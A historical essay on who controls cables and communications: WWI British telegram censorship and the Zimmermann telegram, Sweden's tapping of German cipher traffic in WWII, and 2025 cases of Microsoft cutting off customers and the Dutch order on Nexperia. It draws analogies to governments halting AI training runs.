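Commercial telegrams contained prices, quantities, ships and the names of buyers. According to the historian Richard Dunley, reading them gave Britain an unprecedented record of world trade. Officials used it to decide which cargoes to seize on their way to neutral ports and which firms to blacklist for trading with the enemy. A cargo of copper for a Danish merchant might look harmless until a telegram linked the merchant to a buyer in Hamburg.

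The system depended on the navy as well as the censors. Britain wanted to look lawful, and evidence about a particular cargo made the blockade easier to defend. But the chapter *Postal Censorship and the Alchemy of Victory at Sea* argues that only overwhelming sea power could make every neutral tolerate British interception of its mail, which neutrals thought illegal. The same was probably true of telegrams.

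Americans suspected that Britain was also using the system for its own trade. *Nexus* (Rielage and Winkler, 2009), a review of the historian Jonathan Winkler's book on American communications in the war, concludes that they were right and that the commercial information helped British firms, often at the expense of American ones.

### News from Germany

In the weeks before the war, about a third of American newspaper stories about the crisis came from Germany. In the year from August 1914, by Dunley's figures, 70% of war stories on American front pages came from Allied sources, and the share that came directly from Germany never rose above 4%.

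The earlier figure covers all stories about the crisis, while the later ones cover only front pages, and Dunley doesn't name the study behind them. Even so, a fall from a third to no more than 4% is too large for the change of measure to explain. Germany's share of front-page stories was that low even though it could also reach American editors by radio from Nauen.

American newspapers relied on Allied news, and most of what Americans read about Germany had passed through a British censor. According to Dunley, they knew about the censorship and remained sceptical.

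### The Zimmermann telegram

President Wilson hoped to negotiate an end to the war, so he let German diplomats send messages through American diplomatic channels. The Germans handed them in at the American embassy in Berlin. The Americans relayed them to Copenhagen and then by cable through Britain to Washington. Wilson at first required messages in plain language but later allowed code.

On 16 January 1917 the embassy accepted a coded message from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister. Fairclough writes that he had considered sending it by submarine, but the voyage would have taken too long, as Germany was to begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February. The message was for the German ambassador in Washington, who was to forward it to his colleague in Mexico. If the United States entered the war, Germany would offer Mexico an alliance and help it recover Texas, New Mexico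 and Arizona.

Codebreakers at the British Admiralty had read part of the message by the next day. Their chief, Captain Reginald Hall, kept it from the Foreign Office until 5 February while they worked on the rest. He was afraid to use it because anyone who saw it would ask how Britain had got it, and the truth would reveal to Germany that Britain had broken its codes and to the United States that Britain was reading its diplomatic traffic.

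The British got their cover story by obtaining a copy of the telegram in Mexico City. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message there by commercial telegraph, in an older code, and a British agent bribed an employee of the Mexican telegraph office for its copy. The British could then say that they had obtained the telegram in Mexico, which was true of that copy. Privately, they gave the Americans the older code so that Washington could check the text against the telegraph company's records.

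On 23 February Arthur Balfour, by then foreign secretary, handed the telegram to Page. Newspapers published it on 1 March. Many Americans thought it was a British forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine. The German Foreign Office refused to believe that anyone had broken its codes and looked for a traitor in its embassy in Mexico. The United States declared war in April. Fairclough considers the sinking of American merchant ships the main reason and the telegram an added pressure on Wilson.

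Britain let the telegram reach Mexico, which turned down Germany's offer. If the British had refused to carry coded messages for the American embassy, they would have started a quarrel with Washington, and Zimmermann would have had to find another route or wait for a submarine. By letting the message through, they learned what Germany planned and got proof to show the Americans. They took about six weeks to use the message, and spent most of that time decoding it and hiding how they had got it.

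They did something similar in Argentina, where Germany was building a radio station. After Britain released intercepted telegrams from the German envoy in Buenos Aires and the United States published them, relations between Germany and Argentina broke down and the Argentine government had the station dismantled.

The chief censor's answer to Page in December 1914 rested on the same reasoning. A suspect who thinks his message got through will send another, but he will change his code if he learns that someone stopped it. A government that discovers a dangerous training run may also be tempted to watch it or copy the weights, but it has less to gain by waiting than Hall had, because the run continues in the meantime and the harm the government fears may come from the finished model.

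### Protests, and what Britain gave up

Protests began within days, and by late September 1914 commercial houses and trade boards across the United States were complaining to Washington. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)* (1914), the State Department asked Britain to stop suppressing harmless telegrams and to tell senders when it suppressed one. A Swiss bank reported in November that the censors were stopping all its telegrams about money transfers and grain orders. Danish, Italian and Spanish firms had similar problems. The Swiss government proposed a joint approach to London and Paris, and Ambassador Page joined it.

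Grey's office conceded some details. In December 1914 it allowed a codebook that cotton traders used, which mattered to several American states, and the chief censor began sending Page a daily report of stopped telegrams. In June 1915, after ten months of requests, Grey agreed to notify senders and refund some of their money. Page forwarded the conditions, which required the sender to apply through his own country's telegraph administration, with a written statement from the addressee that the telegram had never arrived. Britain would not refund less than five francs or explain how officials had worked out the sum. It added that the arrangement did not reduce its right to censor.

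Ambassador Page had already given up on the principle by April 1915, when he wrote that he had stopped presenting the latest batch of complaints because he didn't know what else to say. By the time a stopped telegram reached him, weeks had passed and there was no point in sending it on. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, from January 1916, Secretary of State Lansing was still asking for inquiries into selected cases, mainly because, he argued, a flat refusal would make Britain look bad in the United States.

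The Americans could seldom prove who had stopped a message. Grey reported in February 1915 that the British had stopped only three of one group of 60 or 70 telegrams, according to the State Department. French censors also stopped messages, and some telegrams simply went astray. Even official messages were affected. In 1914 British censors at Hong Kong held up telegrams between American army commanders in China and the Philippines, and Britain apologised. The State Department was still raising the matter in 1915. That December the Hong Kong office refused messages in American naval cipher, but Britain allowed them the following month.

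Britain gave way most where senders had another route. British companies also ran cables between North and South America, which Britain censored at first. It stopped in 1915, after American officials argued that censorship could not work while other lines between the two continents were uncensored. Page later recalled that they also said partial control irritated people and gained nothing. Telegrams between the Americas sent through London could still go missing, as some about coffee shipments apparently did, and in June 1915 Page suggested that Americans use a route that avoided British territory. Senders to Denmark or Switzerland seldom had that choice.

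The United States also began censoring after it entered the war. In April 1917 Britain noticed that the Americans were censoring traffic at the Panama Canal, and offered to censor its own lines between the Americas again to stop people using them to get round the new controls. At midnight on 25 July the US Navy began censoring every telegram on the Atlantic cables to, from or through the United States. Lansing asked the British not to relax their own censorship in any way.

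### Radio

Radio, which needed no landing place between the two ends, was the Americans' quickest way around British stations. In May 1915 the State Department asked the telegraph companies to accept messages for a radio station at Tuckerton, New Jersey. Western Union agreed but thought the service unsatisfactory. By September a sender in Stockholm could avoid the British censor by reaching America through the German stations at Nauen and Sayville, though this meant relying on Germany.

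Bryan (1915), in *The Secretary of State to Ambassador Fletcher*, explained that the United States censored radio messages but not cables, and allowed neutral code by radio only if the sender had given the codebook to the censor. The State Department's *Control over wireless telegraphy* lists President Wilson's order of 5 August 1914 on unneutral radio messages. The government worried that stations on American soil might guide warships at sea.

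The order soon led to a dispute much like Western Union's with the British. A British cruiser, the *Suffolk*, sent a message through the American Marconi company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, asking someone in New York for supplies and newspapers. The company's president, John Griggs, protested the government's response. In The Wireless Age's *The Censorship Situation* (1914), he argued that only the Department of Commerce could supervise radio companies, and that the Navy had no authority to impose censors or stop their business. Unlike Western Union, Griggs was objecting to his own government and could cite an American law.

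The Navy learned the most from this. When the United States entered the war, its planners found out how little capacity the damaged Atlantic cables could spare them. War on the Rocks reports that General Pershing, who commanded the American army in France, had so little contact with Washington that he was far more independent than the British and French commanders. By the end of the war, Rielage and Winkler write, the United States had the largest radio network in the world, built mainly by the Navy.

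### Cables, and the takeover of 1918

Building American cables was harder because Britain controlled the raw materials, chiefly gutta-percha, the tree sap that insulated submarine cables. Britain could hold back American plans much as Washington now holds back Chinese AI developers with export licences for chips. Abbatiello, in a review of *Nexus*, adds that Britain also controlled cable manufacture and the only competent fleet for laying it. The Americans also needed places to bring their cables ashore, and in 1917 British and American companies were competing for permission to do so in Brazil, according to the State Department's *Cable-landing concessions granted by Brazil to the Central & South American Co*.

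Meanwhile, the American government took over the country's existing cable companies. In July 1918 Congress passed a resolution, quoted in *A Proclamation* (1918), that let the president take possession of any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system during the war if he thought national security required it. Wilson signed the order for the cables on 2 November, which covered "each and every marine cable system" in American hands, according to the text at Leagle. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, put it into effect on 20 November, nine days after the Armistice. The companies "violently object", Reuters reported in the *Dominion*'s *American State Control of Marine Cables* (1918).

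Burleson wanted to run the two big American cable systems as one. He offered the job of managing them to George Ward, vice-president of the Commercial Cable Company, who declined. Burleson then appointed Newcomb Carlton, president of the rival Western Union, and barred Ward, Clarence Mackay (the president of Commercial Cable) and a third man from any part in running the cables.

Commercial Cable sued, and a federal judge in New York, Learned Hand, dismissed the case. On 2 June 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the government's control of telephone lines under the same resolution. It never decided the cable question, because Burleson had returned the cables before the Court took up the case and the justices treated the dispute as over. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, Wilson had expected the control to end once the countries ratified the peace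 treaty.

The takeover let Washington give orders to American companies and dismiss their managers within weeks. It had no effect on British censorship, because most of those companies' Atlantic cables still came ashore in the British Isles or Canada.

### Yap and the captured cables

Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany gave up its overseas cables to the victorious powers collectively. The British, French and Japanese were already using them. War on the Rocks notes that American officers had concluded after 1898 that an enemy's cables were prizes for the winner to keep. The British and French were now doing that with the two lines they had diverted from New York. A conference in Washington in late 1920 failed to agree on how to divide the cables.

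The small island of Yap mattered to the Americans because the German cables from Guam and Shanghai met there, and from Guam the American cable ran on to the Philippines. Japan had occupied Yap in 1914, and in 1919 the Allied leaders awarded it to Japan, along with Germany's other islands north of the equator. The American government objected that whoever held Yap could read or stop messages between America and China. Britain had held the same power over neutral merchants' messages.

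The two governments settled the matter by treaty in February 1922. Japan kept the island, but Americans got the right to land and operate cables there on equal terms and without a permit, and Japan promised not to censor or supervise their messages. The United States thus got in writing from the host state what Page had failed to get from Grey. Japan still had the soldiers on the island, so the promise would hold only as long as Japan chose to keep it.

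### The cable at Miami

In 1920 Western Union planned a cable from Miami to Barbados, where it would meet a British company's line to Brazil. The British company had exclusive rights to land cables on much of the Brazilian coast. The American government refused permission for the Miami cable because it did not want to open Florida to that company while American companies remained shut out of Brazil. When the cable ship *Colonia* arrived off Florida in August, Navy ships were there to prevent a landing.

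The company tried again, and in March 1921 the U.S. Navy submarine chaser SC-154 fired on a cable ship near Miami. Rielage and Winkler write that the shots did no damage, but the cable did not come ashore.

The government's legal position was weaker than its naval one. A federal court in New York held that the president could not forbid a cable landing without an act of Congress. In May 1921 Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act, which still requires a licence from the president to land or operate a cable connecting the United States with a foreign country. The president may refuse or revoke a licence to protect American security or to help Americans win landing rights abroad. Western Union got its licence in 1922, after the British company had given up its exclusive rights in Brazil.

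An American company wanted to build the cable and land it on an American beach. The US government had no legal authority over the British company, but it used the licence to change how that company behaved in a third country.

### Where Britain's power came from

The British read neutral messages on Western Union's cables, which were American, because the cables landed on British soil. British ownership of lines between North and South America was of little use to the censors, because senders could choose other companies. In northern Europe, Britain controlled both the cables and the stations on the way, and neutral governments protested for years without recovering the right to send a private telegram there unread.

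The American alternatives came too late to help the merchants who had complained in 1914. Radio carried only a small share of wartime traffic, American cables had to wait for materials and landing rights, and the licensing act came two and a half years after the Armistice. Britain was therefore able to use its position throughout the war. It suffered for this afterwards, when its largest customer had a rival radio network and a law for keeping out British-backed cables.

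## Lines through neutral and occupied countries, 1939 to 1945

Britain could read neutral telegrams in the First World War partly because nobody could force it to stop. In 1940 Sweden gained much the same access to German messages, although it was militarily weak and German forces were taking over the countries around it.

Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. The next day the German minister in Stockholm asked for permission to send messages between Berlin and Oslo over a cable on Sweden's west coast, according to *The Breaking of Geheimschreiber*, a summary by the US National Security Agency. Swedish officials raised some objections so that the Germans would not guess that Sweden meant to tap the line, then agreed.

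Germany started using the cable on 14 April and gradually leased more Swedish lines, which linked Oslo with Berlin, Trondheim, Narvik and Stockholm. A line to Helsinki followed in 1941. The German army in Norway needed a fast connection to Berlin that was harder to overhear than radio. The tapping was legal because Swedish wartime rules allowed the state to tap lines that foreigners leased across its territory. Ulfving and Weierud explain this in *The Geheimschreiber Secret*, using the archives of Sweden's signals intelligence agency.

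At first the messages were in plain German, but the operators mentioned that they would soon be using a machine called the *Geheimschreiber*, or "secret writer". By the end of April the Swedes could no longer read much of the traffic.

### How Arne Beurling broke the cipher

The Germans used teleprinters, which are typewriters that send text down a wire. A teleprinter sends each character as five pulses, each either on or off. The *Geheimschreiber*, made by Siemens, flipped some of the five pulses and then shuffled their order. Ten wheels of different sizes controlled both steps, and all of them moved one position after every character. They would return to their starting position only after about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ moves.

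The Swedish military gave the problem to Arne Beurling, a mathematics professor from Uppsala. He had no machine and no description of one. He worked out the design in about two weeks from messages intercepted on 25 May, checking his ideas against messages from 27 May.

Beurling never explained how he did it. Carl-Gösta Borelius, who joined the Swedish codebreakers in 1941, later reconstructed a likely method, which relied on German carelessness. The long lines were often noisy, and a stray pulse could put the receiving machine one step ahead of the sending machine, turning the rest of the message into nonsense. The operators were then supposed to choose new wheel settings and start again. Many cranked the wheels back to the old settings instead, and in extreme cases they sent the same message 20 to 40 times with the same settings.

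When two messages start from the same settings, the machine flips and shuffles the pulses of their first characters in the same way, and does the same for each later pair. If the two characters in a pair match in exactly one of their five pulses before encryption, they therefore still match in exactly one afterwards.

The operators also typed two signals between words, a space and one that returned the machine to letters in case noise had switched it to figures. These two signals match in exactly one pulse. So if Beurling guessed that a character in one message was the "letters" signal, only five of the 32 possible characters at the same place in the other message could be a space. This let him find the gaps between words and then guess the words.

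Ericsson built 32 machines to do the deciphering. The Germans changed their settings at nine each morning, and the codebreakers then waited for enough repeated messages to work out the new ones. They had to do this at least twice a day, since the army and the embassy in Stockholm used different settings. They worked on the embassy's messages first because those concerned Sweden directly.

By November 1942 the Swedes had about 185 people working on this traffic, and that month they delivered more than 10,600 messages. Because they had access to the wire, their copies were as good as those the Germans received. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work from faint radio signals when they attacked a different German teleprinter cipher. In September 1944 Bletchley had 345 people on that cipher and read about 6% of the characters it intercepted. The two ciphers posed different problems,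 and most of the British intercepts were too short to break, but access to the wire clearly helped the Swedes.

The Swedish foreign ministry also told the codebreakers when something important was happening that the German embassy was likely to report to Berlin. The codebreakers could then guess some of the words in the next message.

### What Sweden did with the messages

The Swedes followed the size, position and readiness of the German forces in Norway. A long list intercepted on 21 April 1941 pointed to a general movement north but no build-up against Sweden. On 4 June they learned that strong German forces would gather east of Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, by 15 June. Another message concerned the double pay that soldiers would get after entering Russia. Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June.

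The Swedish government also knew what instructions German negotiators had received from Berlin, according to the NSA, and the security police used messages about German intelligence to watch its agents in Sweden.

To protect the source, the head of military intelligence, Carlos Adlercreutz, restricted who saw the messages, and his staff burned most of them after use. The foreign ministry complained that it was not getting everything it needed. The armed forces did not cancel leave for the midsummer weekend when Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Ulfving suggests that the commanders may have wanted to look surprised, though he has no document that proves it. Captain Hall had a similar worry about the Zimmermann telegram in 1917 but eventually had to show it to the Americans, whereas Sweden could act on most of what it knew without telling anyone.

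Uppsala University's *Arne Beurling* credits his work with helping to keep Sweden out of the war, and Ulfving agrees. This is probably an overstatement if it means that the messages prevented an invasion, because the Swedes found no sign in them that Germany was preparing one and learned little about Hitler's own intentions. But the messages helped Sweden judge how seriously to take German threats. In the spring of 1941, German officials repeatedly gave Swedish contacts threatening warnings, and the Swedes could see that Germany's own messages did not match them. Without that information, Sweden might have conceded more than it needed to, or mobilised in a way that alarmed Germany.

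### Why Sweden kept the lines open

Sweden could have refused Germany's request, because a neutral state may decline to carry either side's messages, as Britain's planners had noted in 1911. But Germany asked the day after invading two of Sweden's neighbours, and the Swedish government was anxious not to provoke it. Closing the lines would have been a hostile act against a country whose army was now on Sweden's western border. Sweden also let German troops cross its territory and kept selling Germany iron ore.

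A Swedish refusal to carry German messages would probably not have hurt Germany much. When the Germans decided to avoid Swedish lines in 1942, they moved their military messages within about four months to cables between Denmark and Norway, and between Finland and the Baltic coast. They might have needed longer in 1940, while they were still fighting in Norway, but a refusal would have inconvenienced them for some months. Sweden would have lost its best source of warning and risked a German reprisal.

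### How Germany found out, and what it did

The first leak did Sweden little harm because it went to the Soviet Union, which was at war with Germany and had no reason to tell the Germans. From August 1941 Allan Nyblad, the courier who carried the deciphered messages across Stockholm, stopped at a rented flat on the way and photographed them for the Soviets. The police caught him in January 1942.

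Finland was fighting on Germany's side. Swedish officers had shared information with their Finnish colleagues, and the Finnish military attaché in Stockholm knew that Sweden was reading German messages. No document from the time records exactly how the secret got out. According to Ulfving, the Germans accused the Finns of gossiping, and the Finns defended themselves by pointing to the Swedish taps. The Germans raised the alarm on 17 June 1942.

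The Germans made two kinds of change. First, they improved their encryption. A new model of the machine appeared on some lines on 21 July, but it had the same wheels as the old one, and the Swedes broke it. In October the Germans told operators to begin each message with a random word, so that codebreakers could not guess the opening. The instruction apparently gave *Sonnenschein* ("sunshine") as an example, and many operators used that word.

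Second, the Germans stopped sending their important military messages through Sweden, which worked much better. From October 1942 they sent the teleprinter traffic with Oslo and Rovaniemi by other routes, in some cases over cables laid specially for it. Sweden could no longer follow the forces in Norway and Finland as closely.

The German embassy could not move its messages in the same way because any wire out of the building crossed Swedish territory, so its traffic remained readable until the Germans improved their encryption. Ulfving dates this to May 1943, when a change in how operators set the machines made the messages almost impossible to read, while the NSA dates it to the beginning of 1944. The codebreakers' records show that they delivered 678 messages on their busiest day, in October 1943, though some of these may have been old or have come from a second type of German machine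 that they had broken that year.

### A Danish company cut off from its cables

The Great Northern Telegraph Company, founded in Copenhagen in 1869, connected Britain with Russia through Scandinavia, and Russia with China and Japan. In 1938 it was Denmark's largest private limited company. The Copenhagen Post reports that it was the only foreign company Stalin allowed to stay in the Soviet Union in the 1930s.

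After the German invasion, the company's head office lost contact with its foreign offices and could not use its international cables. Iversen (2001), in *Struggling for Survival or Building an Empire?*, a draft paper based on the company's archives, reports that the company paid no dividends from 1940 to 1945. In a 1943 letter to the Danish commerce ministry, the managing director, Bent Suenson, described the North Sea cables and the connection to East Asia as blocked. He worried that countries that had granted the company concessions would get used to handling their telegrams without it.

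Two of its repair ships, the *Pacific* and the *Store Nordiske*, were working out of Shanghai. In May 1940 both sailed for Hong Kong, then a British colony, where they replaced the Danish flag with the British one and went on repairing cables. John Elmgreen, whose father was an engineer on the *Store Nordiske*, tells the story in a comment on IDJ and HF's *Cable ship in HK harbour 1960s*. The *Store Nordiske* left late because it first had to mend a cable that an American passenger ship had broken with its anchor. As it sailed south, an Australian destroyer fired a warning shot across its bow and put an armed crew aboard, because a Danish ship now counted as an enemy vessel.

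The company had less freedom after Japan captured Hong Kong in December 1941. Its local office had about 180,000 Hong Kong dollars in a British bank and could not withdraw it. Ride (1943), a British colonel who gathered intelligence on the occupied colony, reported in *Great Northern Telegraph Co* that the office got 10,000 dollars early in 1942 through the Danish minister in Tokyo, and then more from Tokyo and the company's Shanghai office. The company cut the Danish staff to two-thirds pay and the local staff to half pay, and had let the local staff go by July. By February 1943 only the man in charge and a few pensioners still drew money from the office.

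Great Northern's board in Copenhagen still controlled the company's money and the ships within its reach. It sold one repair ship to the Soviet Union in August 1940 and bought another in 1941, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *The Great Northern Telegraph Company*. It also prepared for a future without telegraphs by holding industrial shares, which were worth 6.8 million kroner in 1940 and 20.3 million in 1946.

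After the war, a group of shareholders asked the board to close the company and pay out what was left. The board refused and tried to win back the company's old routes. Suenson's fear came true in China, where negotiations failed after the communist revolution of 1949. The connection from Europe to Japan reopened in December 1948, but only two of the company's cables in the Far East, both between Vladivostok and Nagasaki, came back into use. In 1949 its telegraph income was still below 10 million kroner, compared with 14.5 million in 1939.

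### Italian cables and British stations

Britain again cut its enemies' cables as soon as it could, including two German lines in September 1939, one from Emden to Lisbon and one to New York. This did less damage than in 1914 because shortwave radio could by then carry messages between continents, as the naval historian Andrew Boyd explains in *The security of subsea cables*.

Italy declared war on 10 June 1940, and the Royal Navy almost immediately cut the cables of Italcable, the company that connected Italy with Spain and the Americas. Pérez Jiménez and Quintana Navarro (2025) write in *Italcable en España* that the British diverted one of the cables to Gibraltar, where it later carried messages for the Allied conference at Casablanca.

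Italcable took about a year to work round this. In June 1941 Spain, which was officially out of the war but sympathetic to Italy, let the company build radio stations in Barcelona and Las Palmas to reach Brazil. In August 1942 Brazil joined the Allies and seized the company's property there. Spain took over the two radio stations in October 1944, after moving back towards neutrality. After the war Brazil returned the company's cables and Spain paid it compensation, but Italcable did not have its whole route back until March 1953, almost thirteen years after the navy cut it.

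Italy cut British cables in the Mediterranean too. *Cut by Italians* (1940), an Evening Post report from that December, described radio circuits in the Far East as swamped with messages that would normally have gone by cable. British cables fared worse in Asia, where Japan captured the cable stations in Malaya and the Dutch East Indies along with the territory. In the 1920s and 1930s Britain had planned to cut Japan's cables in any war, as Dunley notes, but Japan's victories in 1941 and 1942 left little chance to do so.

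The British company Cable & Wireless lost control of an 18,000-mile chain of cables for more than three years. The Northern Advocate's *Repairing Far Eastern Cable Communications* (1945) reports that in September 1945 the company had operators waiting in Colombo and Rangoon to follow the army into each station, and was preparing ships to repair the damage. The company owned the cables throughout, but it needed an Allied victory to get back into the stations.

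### Cutting a cable to read the messages

By 1945 the Allies could read much of Japan's radio traffic, but not the messages that the Japanese army headquarters in Saigon sent by undersea cable to Singapore and Hong Kong. Frontline's *First RAN Operation off Vũng Tàu* says that the Americans proposed cutting these cables. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says they wanted to judge from the resulting radio messages whether Japan was ready to surrender. The plan became Operation Sabre.

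On 30 July 1945 the British midget submarine XE4, commanded by an Australian lieutenant, Max Shean, dragged a hook along the seabed near the mouth of the Saigon River to catch undersea cables, and divers swam out to cut them. The depth was dangerous for men breathing oxygen, and two other divers had recently died at similar depths. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told Naval Divers Cut Jap Telephone Cables* (1945) credits XE4's divers with cutting both the Singapore and the Hong Kong lines. The Naval Historical Society credits them with cutting the Singapore line, and credits a second submarine, XE5, with cutting the Hong Kong line near Hong Kong.

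Sweden had kept a cable open so that it could read the messages. The Allies could not get at the stations, so they cut a cable to force messages onto an alternative they could read. Japan announced its surrender about two weeks later, so the Allies had little time to benefit.

### When the owner and the host state differ

Whoever controlled the ground or the surrounding sea decided whether messages could pass. Great Northern still owned its stations in Hong Kong and Shanghai but could not send telegrams through them from Copenhagen. Cable & Wireless was in the same position in Malaya, although its home state was one of the strongest powers in the war. Ownership mattered mainly for money during the war and for claims after it, and those claims depended on the new government. Japan let Great Northern return, but China did not.

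Neutral hosts offered owners and customers more, but they could change their minds. Spain let Italcable build its radio stations when an Axis victory looked likely and took them away when it no longer did.

Sweden's advantage lasted two years because the Germans did not know about it. Once they found out, they moved their army's messages in about four months, because they controlled the land at both ends of the new routes. The embassy had to stay in Stockholm, and Sweden could read its messages for another eleven to eighteen months. How quickly a customer can escape a host state therefore depends on whether it has somewhere else to go. An AI developer using a foreign data centre is in the embassy's position until it finds another cluster.

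## Microsoft's foreign customers and the Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025

Many organisations keep their email and files on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft can lock these customers out from its head office in the United States. In 2025 an Indian oil refiner, an Israeli intelligence unit and a prosecutor in The Hague each lost some Microsoft services. That autumn the Dutch government tried to control Nexperia, a chip maker with its headquarters in the Netherlands and an owner in China. No government has publicly halted a frontier training run by having services cut off or by taking control of a company, so these cases are the closest tests available.

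### An Indian refiner loses its email

Nayara Energy, an Indian company backed by the Russian oil producer Rosneft, owns a refinery at Vadinar that can process 400,000 barrels a day. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Microsoft suspended its services to the company around 22 July, according to Particle.news (*Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing*). Employees lost access to Outlook email and the messaging program Teams. Nayara said it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

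Nayara, an Indian refiner, complained that Microsoft had suspended its services to the company based only on Microsoft's own interpretation of EU sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft is an American company, but it has a large business in Europe and probably did not want to risk breaking European law.

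Nayara turned to an Indian internet company, Rediff, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. By 28 July Nayara had also sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. The court notified Microsoft of the case and set a hearing for 30 July. Microsoft restored the services a few hours before the hearing.

Nayara said the court had ruled in its favour. But because Microsoft had already given way, the judges did not need to decide whether an American company may apply European sanctions to an Indian customer.

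The suspension lasted about eight days. Nayara cut production at the refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions. Losing ships was a bigger problem for the refinery than losing email. Nayara said afterwards that its business had continued without disruption and that its data was intact, though it had reason to reassure its customers.

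### An Israeli unit moves its data first

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources told the Guardian that the recordings were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

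Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. No government had ordered Microsoft to do this. Its terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* presented the decision as one that any company may make about its customers.

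Smith wrote that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's files. Its investigators had used its own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and found evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

By then, seven weeks had passed since the article appeared. The Guardian's later report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, says that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions.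 If the report is right, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings when Microsoft closed the storage.

Smith said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would not change, and Amnesty International notes that the company still supplies the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

A cloud provider that learned of a dangerous training run from a newspaper might be just as slow, and a developer with seven weeks' warning could easily copy its checkpoints to another country. But the provider would probably find the run easier to detect than a collection of phone calls, because billing records would show a customer using tens of thousands of chips for months without anyone opening the customer's files.

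### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Trump accused the court of acting illegally against the United States and Israel. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people sanctioned.

Three months later, staff at the court told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Khan's bank accounts in Britain had also been blocked, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). Microsoft did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

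In June Smith gave a different account, telling reporters that Microsoft had not ended its services to the court in any way. He acknowledged that someone had "disconnected" Khan's account and said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, the company would not explain what the disconnection involved, and the court declined to comment.

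In 2026 a Microsoft manager told a committee of British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end the email service. Microsoft then apologised and asked the committee to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company still maintained that the court made decisions about individual users, so the correction did not settle who had closed the account.

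The two statements are partly compatible, since the staff were talking about one man's account and Smith about the service to the whole court. Microsoft could have kept the court as a customer while either Microsoft or the court's own administrators, under pressure from it, removed the one user named in the sanctions. Either way, Khan lost his account after his name went on an American list. Nobody has published the date he lost it, so it could have happened anywhere from a day to fourteen weeks after the listing.

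Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's lawyers now let the customer decide on its users' access. A government that wanted to cut off one user might then have to pressure the customer as well as Microsoft.

### The Netherlands takes powers over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that go into cars, phones and most other electronic products. It ships more than 110 billion products a year. Its owner is Wingtech, a company listed in Shanghai, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

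Factories in Germany and Britain produced most of Nexperia's wafers, the thin silicon discs that each carry many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers, and packaged and tested the chips. A single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had handled about 70% of shipments, its manager told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

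On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. He told parliament in a letter that Zhang had been improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company under his own control, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

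The order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia decisions that might harm production, expertise or the company's future in Europe. It did not transfer ownership, and it required normal production and exports to continue at all the company's factories worldwide. The government made the order public only on 12 October.

On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate. That month the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. The Dutch state took part in the case as an interested party. Both the minister and the court have said that the court's decisions were legally separate from the minister's order.

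The United States had just extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its trade blacklist, which affected Nexperia because Wingtech was on the list. The Dutch government sought an exemption for Nexperia and, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), denied that it had intervened because of pressure from Washington. The court later found signs that the threat of sanctions had led Zhang to change the company's strategy without consulting colleagues.

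### China's answer

On 4 October, four days after the order, China required an export licence for everything that Nexperia's Chinese sites delivered to customers. The minister could do nothing about this, although his order covered the whole Nexperia group. Licence applications took a long time, and companies did not know what to expect. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production.

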